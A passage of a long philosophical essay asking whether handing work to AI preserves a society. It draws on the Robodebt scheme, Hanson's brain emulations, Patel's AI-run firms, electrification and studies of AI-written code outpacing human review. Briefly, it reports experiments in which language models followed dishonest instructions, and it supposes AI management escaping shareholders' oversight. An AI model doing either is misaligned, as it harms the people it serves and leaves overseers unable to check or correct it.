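Robodebt applied fixed rules that officials had chosen and, unlike present-day AI, learned nothing from data. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of "a system of business rules", and the lawyer Raymond Sun makes the same point in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The case is still relevant because the software replaced people who would have caught many of its errors, and a more capable system could do the same.

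### How averaging produced false debts

People on benefits reported their earnings for each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, and the law based their benefit on that fortnight's income. Employers reported pay to the tax office, but could give a single total for the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one. If that average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

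Suppose a student claims a benefit from July to December, when she has no work, and truthfully reports no income. In January she takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
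|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | None |
| Benefit the average would allow | $200 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | $400 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,200, and a 10 per cent penalty raises it to $5,720. She owes nothing.

Replying to the department might not help her. The website asks her to confirm her employer's name and the $26,000. Both are correct, so she confirms them, and she gets no warning that the software will then spread the money over the whole year.

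A yearly income total is too coarse to show whether someone owes money. A person who earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported no income really would owe it, but someone with uneven earnings could have the same total and owe nothing. The clerk who kept one card for two parts of the lamp network also had too coarse a record. An expert witness to the Commission explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

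### The checks that staff no longer made

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff picked out the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. For each of these, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. An officer who looked into the student's case would have learned that she started work in January.

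Under Robodebt, the department stopped checking with employers, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. They might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people.

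In 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Some of the others had probably moved house or stopped checking their government messages years before. When people did not respond, the software averaged their income, and by late January 2017 it had issued debts based on averages to 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had reviewed.

A review now took so little staff time that the department could carry out far more of them. Staff used to review about 20,000 cases a year, and from September 2016 the department sent out that many letters a week. Glenn gives the department's estimate for 2016–17 as 783,000 reviews, nearly forty times the old number. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews in the online system before 2017 and 928,751 in the two phases that followed, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after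 newspapers had reported what was wrong.

### Where the warnings stopped

In late 2014, before the scheme began, staff lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need a change in the law, and Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved further work on that basis. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet left out averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that officials would assess income the same way as before. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed that officials had dropped averaging.

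Staff who handled the cases objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, emailed the head of Human Services in February 2017 because she feared that others were misleading the department head about how much had changed, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her warnings went unheeded and she retired that July, the Canberra Times reports. Union leaders told the Commission that their members had repeatedly raised concerns about unchecked averaging from around 2017, according to the Goulburn Post.

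In December 2016 and January 2017, journalists reported demonstrably wrong debts, demands that reached struggling families at Christmas, and the suicide of a young man. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister for human services to explain how averaging produced errors. The department paused the online system in January to improve it, while ministers attacked the critics in the media and insisted that the method of assessment had not changed.

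During the Ombudsman's investigation, officials at Social Services sent his office a new legal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort. The office then asked for any earlier legal advice. When the officials handed over the 2014 advice, they said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the figures. This was untrue, because recipients had always been able to do so. Glenn's report of April 2017 criticised the letters, the website and the planning, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

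Later in 2017 a tax office official asked Human Services to "cease and desist" from using the office's data until the department gave assurances about how it was using them. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that the department refused.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average alone could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's order in each case and kept averaging in all the others. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018, after one such decision reached Social Services, the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

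The scheme ended after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case, the government's lawyers advised that averaging income could not establish a debt. Human Services chose to recalculate the amount instead of defending averaging in court, aiming to reach zero and end the case. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that an average could not support a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped basing debts on averages alone and settled with Amato, and the court declared that such an average could not show that a debt existed.

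### Refunds and findings against officials

*Accountability and justice*, the 2022 report of a Senate inquiry, estimates that the government wrongly claimed $1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. By Holmes's figures, the government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 of them and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. After members of the class appealed, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further $475 million.

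Holding individuals to account took longer. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought significant new evidence unlikely, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It reversed that decision in April 2025. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. The commission blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that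 the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### An organization that misjudges its own work

Joe's mistake is absurd only because his mind is working properly. Chalmers writes that "anything goes" with systems that form their beliefs badly, and that they might believe they are Napoleon.

A department has no feelings to be wrong about, but its staff do compile an official account of its work from statistics, complaints, tribunal decisions and legal advice. At Human Services, this account stayed favourable for years while the evidence against it grew. This is not absurd, because an organization whose staff no longer notice errors, or can't get anyone to act on them, can deteriorate while its leaders report that all is well. So a lack of alarm during a handover is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than a lack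 of alarm in Joe.

About a fifth of the department's reviews ended without a debt, which critics called a 20 per cent error rate. Glenn rejected the term because the old manual reviews had cleared a similar share of people. But the figure included only people the department had cleared. Someone who never saw the letter and received a false debt was recorded as a debtor, so the figure left out the worst errors. The similarity should also have looked odd. Officers used to choose the 20,000 strongest cases out of 300,000, so a system that reviewed far more of them should have found a larger share of people who owed nothing, unless it also started with the strongest cases.

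Glenn's test of accuracy had a similar flaw. He asked whether the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made the decision. The student's $5,200 debt passes this test if the department has only her yearly total. Human Services had made the test easier to pass when it stopped asking employers for information. The Ombudsman's office repeated in its *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* that the debts were accurate in this sense, but acknowledged that the quality of information the department was prepared to act on had changed.

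The comparison with an impaired mind is imperfect because many people in the two departments knew what was wrong. In this respect they were more like Searle's patient, who knows the truth but can't act on it. Chalmers's objection that the patient's brain has no room for such knowledge doesn't apply to a department, because its parts are people with minds.

Automation is therefore only partly to blame. Withnell and Wilson misled colleagues and investigators, which they could have done without computers. Staff also applied Robodebt's method by hand to 100,000 cases from July 2015, before the online system existed. The software made the method cheap enough to use on hundreds of thousands more, and notices could go out without an officer looking at the case. Officials' decision to rely on averages then took effect everywhere at once, without the agreement of people like Taylor.

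A defender of the analogy can also reply that people outside the department noticed the problem, even if the department didn't. Reporters found the false debts within about three months of the full launch, and the courts eventually ended the scheme. On this view, the department was impaired but the society around it was not, and the handover argument is about societies.

This reply has some merit, but almost three years passed between the first wave of news reports and the end of averaging, and most of the reviews took place in between. The correction also came from people whose roles no one had automated, such as journalists, tribunal members, lawyers and judges, and even they did not always succeed. The Ombudsman's office was independent, had human staff and asked the right question, but it depended on the departments for the answer. The court succeeded because the government could not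 simply ignore a ruling or leave it in draft.

### When the reviewers are automated too

If AI systems took over the reviewing as well, they might do some of it better. A system that read every complaint and tribunal decision could have spotted the pattern early, whereas Human Services dealt with the decisions one at a time. Staff lawyers had already identified the legal problem in 2014. But an AI reviewer that got all its data from the department would be in the same position as the Ombudsman's office. It might also be easier to influence than a human reviewer. The Royal Commission found that pressure on a lawyer had affected the 2017 advice in favour of averaging, and in experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out dishonest instructions more readily than people did.

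Replacing reviewers carries a risk that replacing clerks does not. A reviewer can find the mistakes a clerk's replacement makes, but if the reviewer's replacement misses mistakes, the number of known errors falls, which looks like an improvement. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the surgeon also replaces the neurons that Dave uses to judge his own experience, and this is safe only because each chip does exactly what its neuron did.

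Australia already limits what staff can correct in at least one automated system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, an algorithm that determines how much home care older people receive. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report about research by Australia's Centre for Public Integrity, states that the tool regularly underestimates people's needs and that the staff who do the assessments may not change its results. The tool may consist of fixed rules, as Robodebt did, rather than modern AI. But staff who see an error and cannot correct it are in much the same position whatever kind of software made it.

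An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes a similar limit on appeals against automated assessments. A reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order the system to assess the case again, whereas tribunal members during Robodebt could set a debt aside. If the system applies the same rules to the same information, it will give the same answer.

To help officials learn of their mistakes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, publication of important first-level tribunal decisions, and a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission considers those on Cabinet proposals and dealings with the Ombudsman complete. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent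 law on automated decisions and a body to audit them, but according to The New Daily, nothing had changed on either by April 2026. Carney, a former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision, explain the reasons for it and guarantee a right to review. A review would help someone like the student only if the reviewer could look at her payslips and cancel the debt.

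## Firms staffed entirely by copyable workers

In most of the cases so far, the software behaved differently from the people it replaced, at least in some situations. Someone who likes the neuron analogy could blame this on poor replacements and expect better ones to fix it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society in which the replacements are about as good as they could be.

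Hanson's workers are "ems", computer models of particular people's brains. Engineers scan someone's brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em has that person's mental habits and would do a job the way that person would. He assumes that engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks.

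Chalmers's argument applies directly to ems, which are computer models of particular people's brains. If the model reproduces the brain's functional organization at a fine enough grain, the em is a functional isomorph, and organizational invariance implies that it has the same kind of experience as the original person. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's analysis tacitly assumes that ems are as human as we are, and that only about 2 per cent of the book deals with biological people. The neuron-replacement argument would support that assumption, but it gives no reason to think that a society of ems would resemble ours, and Hanson expects it to be very different.

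### Perfect copies in a different society

A firm that needs another accountant can copy its best one. It can also copy a whole team, and it has to train only one em to get any number of trained ones. Hanson expects competition among so many copies to push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running the hardware. Most wages would go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Members of a clan would trust each other more than identical twins do, so each clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over pay as a unit. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, highlights his conclusion that em society would be much more conformist than ours, since most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of a few familiar clans.

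Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. Many would last about an hour, and whatever a spur learned would be lost when its task ended. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for a worker's sleep and leisure.

Copying could weaken the protection that a worker's conscience gives everyone else. If a manager gives a human accountant a dishonest order and she refuses, she remembers the request, so the manager took a risk by making it. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. An em's employer could therefore end the spur that refused, start another from a copy saved before the conversation, and reword the order. Every spur would have the original accountant's scruples,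 but none would remember the earlier attempts, so the employer could keep asking until one agreed. Hanson also expects ems to suspect, in unusual situations, that they are in a simulation, so some might refuse because they thought the order was a test.

Differences in speed would separate ems from one another as well as from humans. The typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, getting through an eight-hour day in 29 seconds and a year in less than nine hours. Two such ems would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk comfortably, because a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, or a tenth of a second as they experience it. Managers would run faster than their staff and so could supervise more of them. Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below it, and the clusters to become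 social classes.

He thinks giving each em one vote would work badly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand ems at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as one em at human speed but have a thousand votes. Weighting votes by speed would remove this advantage but require intrusive monitoring.

None of this requires any em to behave differently from the person it copies. A part's local function doesn't determine how many copies of it there are, what they connect to, how fast they run or how long they last. In the lamp network, suppose an engineer makes a perfect copy of A and puts it between A and B, so that the copy responds to A as A responds to the button. A's signal now reaches B one tick late. The lamp used to need presses on two consecutive ticks, and it now needs presses two ticks apart, although every part follows its original rule.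 Similarly, an office of a thousand different accountants is organized differently from an office of a thousand copies of the best one, however exact the copies are.

In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan also asks why employers, who would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are content to serve. He thinks much of Hanson's detail is therefore roughly the opposite of what would happen. If he is right, em society would be even less like ours. Hanson's numbers are guesses, and he assumes competitive markets with little regulation. But the change in the number of parts follows from cheap copying alone, whichever people employers choose.

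### What owners could do with digital workers

Ems are a thought experiment about copying people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead imagines descendants of today's language models that can do nearly anything a person can and that hold every job in a company, including management. He is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He thinks most people picture a very capable assistant for everyone and overlook five things that owners can do with software but not with staff.

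Companies spend years finding and training good people, but they could copy a first-rate AI engineer at little cost, including skills that nobody has written down. Patel applies this to management. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so he delegates to about 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could fill all those posts with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation.

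Firms staffed by copies of an AI can merge what the copies learn. Copies could send what they had seen back to a central model, either as summaries or in the numerical codes that models use internally. Engineers might also edit the central model directly. A human chief executive knows the company through reports and meetings, after other people have filtered the information. No head of a large company has had the kind of knowledge a central model could have, and most of the reporting structure exists to compensate for that.

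A firm could scale a role by buying more computing time for it. A human chief executive can't think about one decision for a million hours, but a company could buy that much thinking from an AI. Patel thinks $100 billion a year might be a reasonable amount for Google to spend on such thinking, for example to work out how regulators would respond to a takeover. Filling a role would then cost as much as the computing it uses, however rare the skill is among people.

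Distillation trains a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, to reproduce part of what a large one can do. A firm could use it to make narrow specialists, such as a data-centre operator that knows every component in the building. This would change the division of labour, because each human expert needs years of training, while a firm could spread the cost of an AI's expertise over thousands of copies. A distilled model isn't intended to match the original on every input, and in practice it doesn't.

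Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they share. A company made of software could evolve by copying itself in full, varying the copies and keeping the most profitable ones.

Copying, merging or distilling the parts of a brain would not be isomorphic replacement, because copying changes the number of parts, merging gives parts access to states that used to be private, and distillation changes local functions. The number of firms might also change. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging everything through the market, and firms tend to grow larger when internal coordination is cheaper. Patel therefore expects AI firms to be much larger, though not to merge into a single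 one, because a company that loses touch with its customers still makes losses.

Patel thinks a company run by copies of one mind would have no internal principal-agent problem, meaning that no employee would pursue aims other than the company's. Hanson expects coalitions of clans, each made up of copies of one person, to compete for control of firms staffed by brain emulations, and favouritism within clans to do more harm than family favouritism does now. Copies of one mind may well agree with each other, but this helps the owners only if they agree to pursue the company's interest. The copies would also share blind spots, just as employers that use the same screening model share its mistakes. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI management, which would know nearly everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

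### Why factories gained little from the first electric motors

Firms could instead put one AI worker in each human post, but the history of electric power suggests that they would gain much less.

Steam-powered factories ran on one huge engine. An article on History News Network explains that owners stacked the factory floors around the engine because shafts and belts carried its power to the machines. The belts all ran at the same speed. Power stations were operating in New York and London by 1881. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied only around 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories by about 1900, and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

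Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, as James Pethokoukis recounts in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. This was close to an isomorphic replacement. The machines stayed in the same places and ran at the same speeds, so the factory was hardly more productive. Many owners then adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shafting for several machines.

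The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support overhead shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey ones, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the figure was more than 5 per cent. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

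David and Wright think the surge came from reorganization together with cheaper electricity during the First World War, higher wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s. They blame much of the earlier delay on old factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. By analogy, established companies might spend years replacing workers one for one with AI while new companies build around AI from the start.

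*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the automated corporation that its author does not offer as a prediction, follows a similar course. Workers first consult AI systems about individual tasks. Managers then redesign the work so that more of it comes in forms that software handles well, and by the late 2030s many slow adopters have lost out to cheaper competitors. Companies call briefly on specialized systems for each task, so no artificial employee replaces a human one, and no part of the new company corresponds to a clerk in the old one.

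### Code that arrives faster than people can check it

Chalmers's switch works only when both circuits run at about the same speed, so he treats a much faster or slower isomorph as an exception to the Dancing Qualia argument. He replies that the surgeon could slow down or speed up the isomorph before running the test. The only remaining possibility is that a change of speed alone alters experience, which he thinks would be arbitrary.

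His answer seems good enough for a fast em, which engineers could slow down. A company could likewise run its AI workers at the pace of the people around them, but that would remove much of the reason for having them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output within a year with the help of AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of new ones.

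| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

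Nobody had replaced these reviewers, but they worked less thoroughly because the colleagues who sent them work had sped up. The company then gave much of the reviewing to AI as well. Matching each AI system to the programmer it helps or replaces would not prevent this, because the change occurs in a neighbouring part of the company that is still human.

The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. Developers merged about the same share of changes as before and reversed no more of them. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the changes, some faults may also take longer to find, as they did at Human Services. The size of the gain is uncertain because the company had unlimited AI budgets and developers chose when to start using the tools.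 The most cautious of the main estimates is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The gain was about 44 per cent in code collections begun since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones, a pattern similar to that of the old factories.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180 per cent more batches of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

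The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage in which code and human effort count equally and both start at 1, the formula is:

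output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.21 times its original level. Ten times as much code raises it to about 1.26 times, and adding more code would not raise it past that. If code and human effort both doubled, output would double.

A company that has automated coding therefore has a strong reason to automate reviewing, and then any other step that slows its work. As a result, a mix of fast AI systems in some roles and people in the rest is hard to keep stable. Demirer and colleagues caution that they could measure quality only indirectly, that their data exclude software that companies write for their own use, and that software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far.

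### Whether law, liability and customers will hold firms in place

Firms may not be free to reorganize as far as Patel and Hanson expect, since they depend on customers and have to obey the law. Customers seem to limit how much the extra speed is worth. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no rise in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them. If this continues, companies will have less reason to speed up, but they will still have little reason to keep a human form of organization, because people who download an app seldom know or ask who wrote it.

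The law can require people to hold particular posts. In *Looking back from 2041*, all but two small countries still insist on human boards of directors, and several jurisdictions still require human company officers, but these people increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI systems. The scenario is fictional, but there is some real evidence for it from the software company, whose reviewers kept their role and approved many more changes without comment. A rule that a person must approve each decision doesn't ensure that the person has time to think about it. He et al. recommend that organizations set targets for thoroughness of review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. Legislators could borrow the idea, though depth of review is harder to measure than a signature.

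Liability works better against companies with a lot to lose. In the same imagined history, the United States and the European Union make AI providers liable when their services help a client break the law, and the main providers stop serving such clients. Small companies take on those clients instead. Suppose one of them pays its owners $1 million a year and has a one in ten chance each year of a $50 million judgment against it. The expected damages are $5 million a year, more than the profit, but the owners can lose only the company, so they still expect to make money by running it.

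A law against copying would do more to preserve how society is organized, because most of the changes Hanson predicts depend on cheap copies. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks this would require strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. Any country that allowed copying could offer its firms cheaper workers than other countries could.

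## Can the argument be repaired?

A defender of the neuron analogy could accept that a handover breaks Chalmers's conditions and still try to save the conclusion. Chalmers needed those conditions for a brain, and weaker ones might be enough for a civilization. A civilization might survive if a few of its large features persist, or if people go on receiving the same things from it. Survival might also come in degrees, so that keeping most of a civilization would be enough. Alternatively, developers could put more effort into building replacements that meet the original conditions.

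### Keeping only the main features

In 1830 only a small minority of British adults could vote, and by 1930 nearly all of them could. In the same period, machines took over much of the country's manual work and millions of people moved to the cities. Few would say that British civilization ended during that time. If replacing a retiring judge breaks Chalmers's condition because the successor decides cases differently, then the condition is far too strict for a society. A defender of the argument can fairly say that only some features have to persist.

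But Chalmers had a reason to require a fine-grained match. He notes that a brain, described coarsely, probably has just two parts, its hemispheres, whose states depend on each other. That description also fits thermostats in two adjoining rooms, and nobody thinks they have a person's experiences. A coarse match would ruin the Fading Qualia argument too. Joe's case is puzzling only because he says and judges exactly what Dave does. If the surgeon had matched only the overall states of the two hemispheres, Joe might say that the uniforms looked washed out, and he might well be right. So the description has to be fine enough to fix what the system would say and do in any situation.

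This suggests a test for a civilization. We can choose something worth preserving and ask whether every society with the listed features would have it, even in situations that haven't come up yet. For example, someone who wants people to be able to remove a bad government might list regular elections, honest counting and a law that the loser must leave office. Two countries could share all three. In one, the soldiers are citizens, and many would refuse to keep a defeated president in power. In the other, the army consists of machines that obey the president. The difference appears only when a defeated president refuses to leave.

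The list therefore has to include who would enforce the result, and probably also who counts the votes and who controls the news. It may leave out most clerks and shopkeepers, since elections don't depend on how a shop assistant greets her customers. A coarser description can be justified this way for one property at a time, but the justification comes from facts about elections and armies, not from the argument about neurons.

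History also supports this repair less than it seems to. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that firms needed workers and states needed soldiers and taxpayers throughout industrialization and the extension of the vote, those changes can't show that this need was unnecessary. Mass suffrage also gave ordinary people more control over the state, whereas a handover could give them less.

The people who judge that Britain survived also grew up in the Britain that these changes produced, so they are a little like SiliBob, whose memory changed along with his experience. A hand-loom weaver from 1800 might have judged differently.

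### Asking only for the same outputs

A defender could judge a society by what it does rather than by how it works inside. People want hospitals that cure them and courts that settle their disputes. If a society run by AI responded to every situation exactly as the old one would have, including rare situations, it is hard to see what anyone could object to. This standard is demanding enough to rule out, for instance, the models that carried out dishonest instructions, because their outputs were different.

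Block attacked the equivalent idea about minds in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. English has a finite number of words, so people can type only finitely many conversations in that time. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining how one particular person, Aunt Bertha, would reply. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

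The list would be absurdly long. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of ten turns, there would be 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible series of questions. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking, including coming up with any good puns it makes.

He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop treating Jones's play as evidence of his intelligence, even though the moves were the same.

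One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its designers. Block replies that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would do its own thinking, just as people do even though their parents helped to form their minds. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, outward behaviour is still the right evidence of intelligence, but an hour of sensible answers isn't enough.

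Block's machine matches Aunt Bertha's replies, but it isn't a functional isomorph of her, because its parts and the links between them are nothing like those in her brain. Organizational invariance therefore doesn't apply to it.

Better support for this repair comes from the science of consciousness. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) criticises theories on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Two such theories, integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, imply that a system is conscious only if signals loop back within it, so a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, would never be conscious. Yet for any network with loops, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs to any desired accuracy.

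For example, one part with a loop can control an alarm light that comes on when someone presses a button and then stays on. The part is on whenever the button is down or the part was on one tick earlier. Ten parts in a row can do the same job for ten ticks without a loop. Part 1 is on if the button is down at tick 1, part 2 is on if part 1 was on or the button is down at tick 2, and so on, with the light following each part in turn. Someone who watched only the button and the light for those ten ticks could not tell which device was inside.

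Doerig and colleagues then imagine surgeons replacing the parts of the brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same signals as the old tissue. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music, and every experiment that relies on what she says or does gives the same result as before. They argue that measuring her brain can't show whether she hears anything, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what researchers are trying to discover. Proponents of theories that require loops must therefore either accept that she hears, which makes their theories false, or deny it on grounds that no experiment could test.

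In Chalmers's series the surgeon matches every neuron, but here the surgeons match only a region as a whole, and its internal workings can be quite different. If that is enough for hearing, perhaps AI could take over a whole ministry without any part of the AI corresponding to an individual official.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would make the theories Doerig and colleagues favour untestable too. Those theories identify consciousness with a function, such as making information available throughout the brain, but a giant table like Block's could give the same outputs without performing that function. Defenders of the unfolding argument have answered that, if the function is defined broadly enough, the table performs it too. The critics think this comes close to saying that only behaviour matters. They add that researchers can also look inside the brain. For example, they could briefly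 disrupt the looping signals in volunteers' brains, or in their own, and find out whether the experience changed.

These are good replies, and the first is more damaging. The unfolding argument shows that outputs can't distinguish two systems with the same outputs, which limits one kind of evidence. It doesn't show that the systems are alike in everything that matters.

The limit hardly applies to a society, because anyone can read its laws, visit its prisons and talk to the people who live there. Most people who care how it works also live in it. Two countries could export the same goods and keep the same treaties even if one were a police state. The defender can respond by moving the boundary so that whatever each citizen receives counts as an output. This version of the repair is much better, but it still leaves out what citizens do.

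A committee could write a table that lists every situation a country might face and the law its citizens would choose in each. From then on, a computer would look up the situation and enact the law. The citizens would get exactly the laws they would have passed, but they would no longer decide anything. Block contrasts his machine, which gives replies its programmers wrote before the conversation began, with a two-way radio, which relays replies from a person who hears the question. A parliament that works well is more like the radio, because its members consider each situation when it arises.

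Block also considers what his machine would say about the latest news. He suggests that the programmers could have it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years, or they could revise its list from time to time. But a machine without current information can't govern a country, and if the programmers keep revising the list, they are governing instead of the machine.

### Survival by degrees

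Chalmers's argument has no rule for a replacement that is nearly right. The philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival allows for such cases.

In Parfit's combined spectrum, surgeons carry out one of a long series of possible operations. At the near end they change a few of a person's cells and memories. At the far end they replace everything, and the result is someone with a body and mind like the film star Greta Garbo's. *Parfit's combined spectrum*, a set of lecture notes, points out that it is clear at both ends whether the patient survives. The patient survives the loss of a few cells, and the person at the far end is someone else. When half the body and mind are like Garbo's, there seems to be no answer. Parfit calls the question "empty" because someone who knew exactly which cells and memories the surgeons had changed would know all there was to know.

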